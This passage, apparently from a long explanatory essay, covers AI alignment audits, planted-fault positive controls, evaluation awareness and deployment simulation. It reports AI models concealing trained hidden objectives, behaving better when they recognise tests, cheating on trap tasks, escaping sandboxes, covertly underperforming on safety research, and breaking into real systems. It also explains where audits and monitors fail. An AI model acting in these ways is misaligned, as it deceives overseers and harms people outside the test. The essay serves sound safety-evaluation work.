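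Measuring distance in the AI model's internal representations may be more informative. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studied models that learned bad behavior from a narrow set of examples. The further a prompt was from those examples in the model's representations before the training, the less the bad behavior spread to it. If good behavior fades in the same way, developers could use this distance to choose near, middle and far test cases and see how quickly the failure rate rises.

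The most direct way to check that held-out cases differ enough from the main test is to train a decoy, a copy of the model trained only on cases like the main test. If the decoy also does well on the held-out cases, they are too similar to the main test to expose a narrow habit. Anthropic's audits passed this check. Copies of Sonnet 4 trained on dilemmas like the test did well on the dilemmas but no better on the audits. A decoy can't detect reward-seeking, which requires a test that changes what the model believes about its grader.

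Repeated runs of one situation add as little evidence as reworded prompts do, so a model with no failures in 180 environments could still fail in up to about 1.7% of such environments (3/180). The developer should also not use the far cases to choose between training sets, and should test the finished model on them. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers had reduced several failures in other models, but it had not tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

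## Audits of AI models with a fault put there on purpose

When a safety audit finds nothing wrong with an AI model, either the model has no serious fault or the audit missed it. Chemists handle the same problem with a positive control, a sample they know contains what they are looking for. If a test finds no lead in tap water, and also finds none in water with lead added, the first result is worthless. AI researchers can do much the same by training a fault into a copy of a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

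### What a clean audit is worth

An audit's detection rate, d, is the probability that it reports a fault in a model that has one. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it reports a fault in a model that has none. Both matter, since an auditor who condemned every model would have a perfect detection rate. If π is the probability that we gave to a fault before the audit, then after a clean result it should be

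π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a serious fault (π = 10%) and an audit wrongly flags 5% of sound models (f = 5%). Of the 900 sound models, 855 pass. If the audit detects 80% of faulty models, the other 20 also pass, so a model that passes has a 20/875 chance of being faulty, or 2.3%. If it detects 20%, then 80 faulty models pass and the chance is 80/935, or 8.6%, which is only slightly lower than the 10% chance before the audit.

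Repeating a weak audit helps only if later runs can catch faults that earlier runs missed. If each run had an independent one-in-five chance of catching the fault, five clean runs would lower the probability of a fault from 10% to 4.5%. But if the audit always catches one kind of fault in five and never catches the other four, repeating it adds no information.

### The blind auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. First they trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong. Then they trained it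 to exploit some of these flaws. It went on to exploit others described only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired the general objective. They also trained it to conceal the objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking the model into odd behavior, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find the objective.

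Three successes out of four are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, so we can't tell from the game which of the two audits in the example above is closer to reality. All four teams also looked for the same fault in the same model. The searchable documents may have made the game easier than a real audit, because the training data contains no written description of a fault that arises by accident.

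Human teams can't easily provide better numbers because they are scarce and can't repeat an audit once they know what the fault is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI investigator that can start each audit afresh.

### AuditBench

AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. Some are obvious, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in certain circumstances, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

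The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, training some models on example conversations that showed it and others on 40,000 documents that described it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a milder or a harsher method. The milder method used examples of answers that did not reveal the behavior. The harsher method added the model's own confessions, marked as bad. Combining the two planting methods with the two methods of training against confession, for each of 14 behaviors, produced 56 models.

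The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about the planted behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator had 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
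| Chat, plus forced openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus continuations of ordinary text | 58.0% |

The last three tools work by getting the model out of its role as an assistant, in which it has learned to withhold information. A helper model wrote many varied prompts for them. Without the helper, these tools were no better than chat, partly because the investigator didn't use them well. It never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it could have. The honesty tool made the audits worse because it led models to claim faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

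How the researchers planted the fault mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time when the model had learned its behavior from documents and had the milder training against confessing, and 22.2% of the time when it had learned from conversations and had the harsher training. In the second case, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

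The investigator also found some behaviors nearly every time and others almost never. With chat alone, it identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model. Three runs would miss 27% of planted faults if each fault had a 35.5% chance of being found on each run, but 64.5% if the investigator always found some faults and never found the rest. The results are closer to the second case, where repetition doesn't help.

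These success rates are not quite detection rates, because all 56 models have a planted behavior and the investigator has that information. It never has to determine whether there is anything to find, and it would presumably make ten guesses about a model with nothing planted too. To measure false alarms, the researchers would have to include such models and let the investigator report finding nothing. Even then, a correct alarm might look false, because Llama has quirks that nobody planted.

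The rates may also be slightly too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models and the averages appear to include those 12. In one of their showcase results, sparse autoencoders raised detection of the bias against regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, but the model tested was one of the 12. The result for favoritism toward Anthropic researchers is better evidence, because that behavior was not used for development. The investigator rarely found it by chat alone but found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models when it could read user messages that the model had written. Many of these imaginary users said that they worked at Anthropic.

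### Faults of known size

An audit that finds a large planted fault may miss a smaller one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) varied the size of the fault by training copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on answers to 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all across the copies. Each copy then answered questions on other subjects, including a set that offered it more resources or independence than its task needed. The right response to those offers was to decline.

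Kaplan first checked for false alarms by sampling every version of the models twice and comparing the two samples, which should differ only by chance. Over 40 versions and three sets of questions, the 95% intervals wrongly indicated a difference in 3 of 120 comparisons (2.5%). This rate reflects only random variation in sampling and doesn't account for differences between servers, which could change the same model's score by about 3 points.

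The next test was the positive control, a copy trained only on harmful answers. It declined the extra resources 84.5% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the copy trained only on correct answers, so the method could detect a large fault. In an earlier trial, the drop was about 18 points. Kaplan had picked this set of questions because it showed one of the clearest effects in that trial, and so wrote new questions before measuring the drop again. On the new questions, it was 12 points.

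Qwen can reason before it answers, and operators can switch this off. Kaplan tested the copies with reasoning on and off. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often each copy declined than the copy trained on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
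| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the method would usually detect a change of about 3 points, so it found nothing in the copy at 75%. With reasoning off, the same copy was 30 points worse. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and an audit with reasoning on is little evidence of how the model will then behave, although the first audit was arguably right about the condition it tested. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. The positive control alone would not have revealed the problem, because the largest fault showed up in both conditions.

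### Whether planted faults are too easy

The main objection to all these experiments, which Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, is that a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training the model on one subject, and other researchers have found that such training leaves clear traces in a small part of the model's internal activity. A fault that develops gradually over a long training run might be spread more widely. In that case, an audit would be worse at finding natural faults than its results on planted ones suggest.

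A planted fault can also be harder to find than a natural one. The AuditBench models were specially trained to conceal their faults, whereas a model that develops a fault by accident may show it to anyone who asks the right question. Researchers can plant the same fault in several ways and focus mainly on the worst result, which in AuditBench was 22.2%. This helps, but as Sheshadri and colleagues say, nobody knows which method produces faults most like those of future models.

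A more realistic approach is to train a model under conditions in which faults arise on their own. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a model learned to cheat on real coding tasks during training and then misbehaved in unrelated ways. After safety training on chats, it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This supports the objection, at least for audits that rely on conversation, as AuditBench's investigator mostly does.

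Auditors can also use known natural faults and check whether their search finds them again. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August it discovered that the scan had left out a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found all four incidents again and nothing else as serious.

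Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also alike, since they all came from tests built by the same partner with the same mistaken internet connection, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the wider search. The first scan missed an incident because it was in transcripts that nobody had included, so planting a fake incident among the 141,000 that were scanned would not have exposed the gap. A control has to go through the whole process, including the choice of what to examine.

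Because of the objection, a positive control is better at showing that an audit is unreliable than that it is reliable. If auditors miss a planted fault that was probably easy to find, we have good reason to distrust their clean results, but they may find it and still miss a natural one.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe fault that affects their behavior everywhere without the company knowing. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to produce bad behavior, the training these models received, and the results of its alignment assessment.

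The last reason relies on an audit that found no fault, so its strength depends on the audit's detection rate. The other reasons may not be fully independent of it. If Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models comes from similar audits, a kind of fault that such audits can't find would have gone unnoticed in those models too.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring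 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These judgements are consistent because a model that can't do catastrophic damage is low-risk whether or not it has a hidden fault. METR could therefore accept the conclusion without trusting the audit. As models become more capable, this argument will weaken, and the case for safety will depend more on audits whose detection rate is in doubt.

METR's review did not test that detection rate. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

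An earlier case shows that the absence of known incidents can be weak evidence of safety, because a serious incident can go unnoticed for months. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, although it found several of the supporting arguments weak. METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without incident. But an early version of the same model was responsible for the fourth break-in in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August, seven months later. The break-in happened in a security test, so METR's statement about public use still stands.

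A blind control would address METR's doubt more directly. Anthropic could give its auditors a mixture of models, some with severe planted faults and some without, and publish how often they were right. To show with 95% confidence that the audit detects at least 80% of such faults, the auditors would have to find 14 out of 14, or 21 out of 22, and the faults would have to be different enough to count separately. The false-alarm rate can be measured less precisely. In the example at the start of this section, raising it from 5% to 20% would increase the chance that a model which passes the stronger audit is faulty from 2.3% to only 2.7%.

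## AI models that behave differently when they think they are being tested

An audit that reliably finds planted faults can still miss a fault that an AI model shows only in situations it takes for real. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of test prompts and never misbehaves on those, but misbehaves on 1% of the prompts it takes for real. On average, one test prompt in 10,000 will expose the fault, so a test of a thousand prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. If the model couldn't recognize tests, the same test would miss the fault only about once in 23,000 attempts.

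### Why more prompts help so little

Let m be the rate of misbehavior in cases the model takes for real, r the share of tests it recognizes, and N the number of prompts. If it never misbehaves in a test it recognizes, then

P(no failures) = (1 − (1 − r) × m)^N

The table keeps m at 1% and varies r.

| Tests recognized | Chance that 1,000 prompts find nothing | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of a failure |
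|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 300 |
| 50% | 0.7% | 600 |
| 90% | 37% | 3,000 |
| 99% | 90% | 30,000 |
| All | 100% | No number is enough |

If a model recognizes a fraction r of N prompts as tests, the N prompts in effect count as only N(1 − r). If the model passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is then 3/(N(1 − r)) instead of 3/N. At 99% recognition, a thousand prompts count as ten, so passing all thousand rules out only failure rates above about 30%.

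Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the prompts as independent. Prompts from one team tend to share a style, a set of tools and invented companies. If a feature they all share reveals that they are tests, the model recognizes every one of them. Testers can fix a lack of long conversations by adding some, but adding prompts may not fix a recognition problem, because the model may recognize the new ones as tests too.

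The model may also misbehave in some of the tests it recognizes, at a rate q, and it may mistake a share s of real cases for tests. In that case

rate in tests = (1 − r)m + rq

rate in real use = (1 − s)m + sq

and the second exceeds the first by

(r − s) × (m − q)

Increasing N reduces sampling error but not this difference, so a bigger test measures the wrong rate more precisely. The difference is zero if the model can't tell tests from real use (r = s) or behaves the same way in both (m = q). If q is larger than m, the test makes the model look worse than it is.

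Researchers who study evaluation awareness have measured four things that are easy to confuse: whether a model can tell tests from real use when asked, whether its internal activity differs between the two, whether it says that it suspects a test, and whether it acts differently in tests than in real use. The last is what makes a test misleading, and any of the other three can occur without it.

### Telling tests from real use

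Much of this research builds on a 2025 benchmark by Needham, Edkins and colleagues, who showed AI models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nine leading models of the time reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

EvalDetectBench, published by Li and colleagues in September 2026, updates the method. It has 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether the conversation seems to come from a benchmark. Needham and colleagues chose their questions based on how well they worked on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose a separate set of questions for each model, because a fixed set lowered some models'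 AUROC by as much as 0.08.

The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's earlier models. For a model that gives a single yes-or-no verdict, AUROC equals (1 + r − s)/2, so a score of 0.89 corresponds to r − s = 0.78. That is well below the 99% recognition in the example above, but some tests are much easier to spot than others, and the 12 did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

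Some of the score has little to do with awareness. The tests in the collection were mostly chats, while the real transcripts included a larger share of coding sessions. We can calculate from those proportions that a model that called every chat a test and every agent session real would score about 0.60.

Li and colleagues found that judges' ratings of real transcripts depend partly on which model wrote the transcript. Six models each judged real sessions written by all six, and every judge rated the sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The writer's identity should have explained none of the variation in the ratings, but it explained 11.25%, enough to change the ranking of the judges. Having the judge rewrite up to nine of the last messages didn't remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own model family, and they offer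 a statistical correction for when there aren't enough.

Whether a model appears to recognize a test also depends on the question it is asked. On tasks from SWE-bench and from GDPval, a test of professional work, GPT-5.4 answered "test" 0–5% of the time when asked about the motive behind the request, but more than 89% of the time when asked where the same transcripts came from. Both answers are defensible because these benchmarks are built from realistic work, but nobody knows which judgement would affect the model's behavior.

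Smaller open models are worse at this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them on 500 of the chats that Needham and colleagues collected. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times larger added about 0.07.

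Much of even this modest skill came from recognizing format. Nayan and colleagues used another set of 5,733 prompts in which both tests and real requests came in two styles, one like a benchmark and one casual. The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about the level of guessing, because it had been calling anything laid out like a benchmark a test. Relying on format can still distort a safety test if the model behaves differently on text that looks like a benchmark, but testers could prevent this by changing the layout.

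### What models represent and what they say

A model's answers to direct questions don't show whether it distinguishes tests from real use when nobody asks. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an internal signal of this distinction in six open models. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "real user" or "AI evaluator", and averaged the differences in each model's internal activity between the two prompts in a pair. The average was a direction, and they could score any new prompt by how far the model's activity lay along it.

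The direction separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models, although it was derived from neither source. This result uses the layer of each model that did best on the test data, which slightly inflates it. In the Olmo models, whose developer publishes versions from several stages of training, the signal was present before any assistant training and became stronger with it.

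The models rarely mentioned a test. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 3,000 responses from each model on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. Prompts with the strongest internal signal were hardly more likely than the others to produce a remark about testing. In four of the six models, the link between the signal and these remarks was no stronger than for a direction chosen at random.

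Low rates like these depend heavily on the grading. On the shorter scale, with instructions to choose the lower category if in doubt, GPT-5.4 found signs of awareness in only 3% to 6% of the responses from the trained Olmo models. When it graded the same responses again on a scale from 0 to 100, it found some sign in 57% to 67%. Grading can be more stable. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, used three combinations of grader and instructions and found suspicion of a test in 14%, 17% and 16% of the dangerous tasks for which the models showed their reasoning. The rate on harmless tasks was 10%, so danger accounted for only a small part of the suspicion.

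A model can mention being tested less often without recognizing fewer tests. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned it less than Opus 4.5 did, but Anthropic, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, said other analyses suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that two later models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

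### Whether saying it changes anything

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model remarked on being tested about 13% of the time, and generally behaved unusually well when it did. This doesn't show that recognizing the test caused the good behavior, because a crude test might be both easy to recognize and easy to pass.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether recognising a test causes open reasoning models to behave differently. As Heidari and colleagues describe the study, Knecht's team compared responses that the models had produced themselves, and also planted remarks about testing in the models' reasoning. Both methods showed at most a limited effect on benchmark results. Kaplan trained small models on harmful medical advice and found no sign that recognising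 tests had distorted the results. The questions that looked most like tests revealed as much change in the models as the others did.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Heidari and colleagues cite one in which stated awareness of being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. In the o3 experiments described earlier, altering the model's reasoning about tests changed how often it acted covertly. The results probably differ partly because the researchers chose different models and behaviors.

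Knecht and colleagues' experiment may also miss the effect that testers worry about, because adding or removing a sentence in a model's reasoning may change little if the model has already recognized the test from the prompt. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* supports this with 32,170 runs, in which cues in the prompt predicted changes in refusals better than anything the models wrote about testing. When the prompt said that safety researchers would review the response, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse a harmful request, and the open model qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning. In another study that Heidari and colleagues cite, models trained on documents about how evaluations are designed scored safer on safety benchmarks, again without mentioning being tested.

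So the finding that remarks have little effect can be right for those models even if recognition has a large effect. Because Claude and Qwen reacted in opposite ways, testers also can't correct for recognition by subtracting a standard amount from every safety score. Claude may have treated the mention of safety researchers as a legitimate reason to answer, not only as a sign that it was being tested.

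### Shifts in behavior

A single cue can also change how often a model cheats, as peralice found in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). In a trap environment, a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line at the start of the prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior lowered the rate to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%.

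This result comes from a few days' work on one environment and one wording, and peralice calls it tentative. The line could also work as a hint to behave well, without changing what the model believes about its situation. But peralice found a related pattern in other tests. On a benchmark of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, a third of the rate for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, yet it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to be exploitable. Peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that only its response to recognizable traps has changed.

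Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model, through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep the model away from the rest of the computer. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Recognition alone could explain the fall only if Mythos 5.2 recognized about 85% of the scenarios as tests and never broke out in those. Opus 5.5, which says less often that it suspects a test, did almost as well, at 3.3%. A good score evidently doesn't require unusual awareness of being tested, so some of the improvement in Mythos 5.2 is probably real.

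A model's performance can also depend on the stated purpose of a task. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, and about 16% in matched tasks framed as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap, so the safety framing alone doesn't seem to make the tasks harder. GPT-6 Astra didn't report that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the research, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

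This misleads testers in the same way that test recognition does, even though the model isn't recognizing a test. A developer who measured GPT-6 Astra on ordinary coding tasks would overestimate how much safety research it will do. OpenAI could measure the difference because the two sets of tasks were matched.

A model may do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous capabilities, for instance to avoid extra restrictions. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Opus 4.6. Another model read 1,000 transcripts from such tests, and researchers checked the suspicious ones and found no explicit case. They also compared versions of the model from different points in its training on around 200 tasks, since a model that learned to hold back partway through would get worse at some of them. Scores fell on eight tasks. Six of the drops had ordinary explanations, such as more refusals, and the other two remained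 unexplained. This comparison would not detect a model that had held back from the start, and Anthropic acknowledges that subtle underperformance could escape these checks.

### When a model takes a real system for a simulation

Models can also mistake a real situation for a test, which can harm people outside the test. In the four break-ins described earlier, the testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but the models were connected to the internet. The models found evidence that the systems were real, discounted it and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned and reckless, but found no attempt to conceal it.

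In the formula for real use, these incidents belong to the term sq. Suppose a model attacks other systems in half the cases it treats as simulations and never in cases it treats as real. If it mistakes one real case in 1,000 for a simulation, it will attack in one real case in 2,000. Testers therefore shouldn't dismiss misbehavior just because the model treated the test as a simulation, since it could make the same judgment about a real system.

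Anthropic's constitution for Claude says Claude should behave consistently whether or not it suspects a test, and "behave as if the consequences may be real". If training achieved this, m would equal q, and it would no longer matter whether the model recognized a test. In the incidents, the testers' statement that everything was simulated seems to have outweighed this guidance.

### An evaluator that declined to judge

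Anthropic gave early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception, but Apollo declined to issue an assessment of the model's alignment. Heidari and colleagues, citing Anthropic's system card, say this was because the model's frequent remarks about being tested would have made the results unreliable. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated: A Critical Analysis* criticizes Anthropic for treating this as a minor detail rather than a serious warning.

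Apollo's decision makes sense if r is high and the gap between m and q is unknown, because a clean result is then weak evidence about real use. The decision was arguably too cautious if remarks about testing have as little effect as Knecht and colleagues found, but they studied open models, and Apollo could not have known whether Opus 4.6 was similar. Misbehavior would still have been informative, because it would have revealed a problem even if the model suspected it was being tested.

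A developer can report how often its model recognizes tests without reporting how much this changes the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this its main criticism of the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The card doesn't report whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit's results.

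### Matched pairs

The most direct way to get that number is to give a model the same task twice and change only a cue about whether it is a test. If the model takes a share r₁ of the runs for a test with the cue and r₂ without it, the misbehavior rates will differ by

(r₁ − r₂) × (m − q)

A pair therefore understates the effect of recognition unless the model is certain the task is real without the cue and certain it is a test with the cue. Suppose the added line always convinced Fable 5.2 that it was being tested, so that q is 7%, and that it already suspected a test in half the runs without the line. Its rate in the runs it took for real would then be 61%, since the average of 61% and 7% is 34%, its overall rate without the line.

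The choice of comparison also matters. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, framed in various ways, and had another model judge the responses.

| Framing | Average rate of compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |

The top two rows show that the models behaved better when told they were being graded, but telling them that the situation was real had a slightly larger effect. The models may simply have become more careful when the prompt stressed that the response mattered. Experiments that announce a test should therefore include a comparison prompt that announces something else just as prominently.

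Including pairs in which nothing should change also helps. On harmless requests, Nayan and colleagues found an average difference of 0.14 percentage points, so the test procedure added very little noise. Testers should also check what replaces a behavior when it disappears. In a separate experiment on 2,587 pairs, a small DeepSeek model refused 16.5% of requests described as real and 10.7% of the same requests described as hypothetical. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, and compliance hardly changed (11.2% and 11.4%), so the drop in refusals does not by itself show a loss of safety.

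Pairs work best for detecting common behavior. If a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes for real and never in an announced test, a tester needs at least five pairs in which the model misbehaves only in the "real" version before chance becomes an unlikely explanation (0.5^5 is about 3%). To have a 95% chance of getting five, the tester needs about 915 pairs if the model always takes the "real" version for real, and about 91,500 if it does so 1% of the time.

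### More realistic tests

Making tests harder to recognize lowers r. Reducing recognition from 99% to 90% makes each prompt ten times as useful, and reducing it from 90% to 50% makes each prompt another five times as useful. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's efforts to make tests less recognizable, including scenarios that start from real internal transcripts and run on realistic infrastructure. The next section covers tests built from users' real conversations, which go further.

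It is hard to know whether a test is realistic enough to fool the model. A tester can ask the model to sort test transcripts from real ones, as EvalDetectBench does, and revise the tests until the model can't tell them apart. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it unprompted. But this assumes the model answers honestly, which no one has verified. The transcripts may also look real only because of the style of the model that wrote them. Anthropic says that its models may recognize tests more consistently than its measurements suggest.

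If a developer trains a model to stop mentioning tests, the model may still recognize them, and testers will lose a warning sign.

### Adjusting a model's internal activity

If researchers can find the internal signal for "this is a test", they can suppress it during the test and see what the model does. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more, so its original scores had probably been somewhat too good. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) made similar adjustments to open models and found that test awareness significantly affected safety, but in ways that differed from model to model.

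The method doesn't require the model to be honest or to believe a story, but it does require access to the model's internals, which most outside evaluators don't have. It can also change more than intended. Heidari and colleagues found that strong adjustments sometimes made Qwen3-32B, one of their models, return empty responses. A direction learned from pairs of prompts might also reflect benchmark formatting, or overlap with general caution. If it overlaps with caution, suppressing it would make the model less careful everywhere, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model had been behaving well only for the test. Adjusting the model by the same amount in random directions can show whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect, but can't show that the chosen direction affects only awareness.

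Kaplan describes a stricter check by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They knew how it behaved with real users, so they could confirm that the adjustment brought out the same behavior during a test. For a model that learned to recognize tests by accident, this comparison requires a record of how it behaves with real users.

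## Deployment simulation: predicting misbehaviour before release

OpenAI has a large record of how its models behave with real users, because many people let the company use their ChatGPT conversations to improve its models. In June 2026 it published a way to use this record to forecast a new model's behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes putting an unreleased model into conversations that people had with an older one, and counting how often the new model misbehaves. After the release, OpenAI can compare the count with what happened in real use.

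### The five steps

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, after software has removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off just after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add anything important to their list and fix the instructions that another AI model will use to grade each kind. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
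5. After the release, the same grader goes through real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The method simulates only one reply, so it can't show how a conversation might develop differently with the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four reasoning models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They preregistered only the GPT-5.4 forecasts, so those are the hardest test to pass by accident.

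### What the researchers registered

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. One was "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while acting as if it had searched the web.

They registered three hypotheses. The main one was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than a no-change baseline, which uses the real rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, as its forecast.

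The second was that it would beat forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI normally reports results on these prompts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The researchers turned test results into forecasts by fitting a line for each category, relating the logarithm of the test's failure rate to the logarithm of the real rate. They could do this for nine categories, but each line was fitted to data from only three earlier models, so this baseline was rather weak. For non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 failed none of the test prompts, and the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 11.4.

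The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 5 | OpenAI publishes GPT-5.4's system card, with trial forecasts |
| March 6 | The researchers register their forecasts |
| March 12–26 | Users have the roughly 700,000 conversations that will serve as the test |
| April 20 | The researchers register new forecasts from a more realistic simulation |
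| April 21 | They look at the outcomes for the first time |
| Later | They correct two errors |

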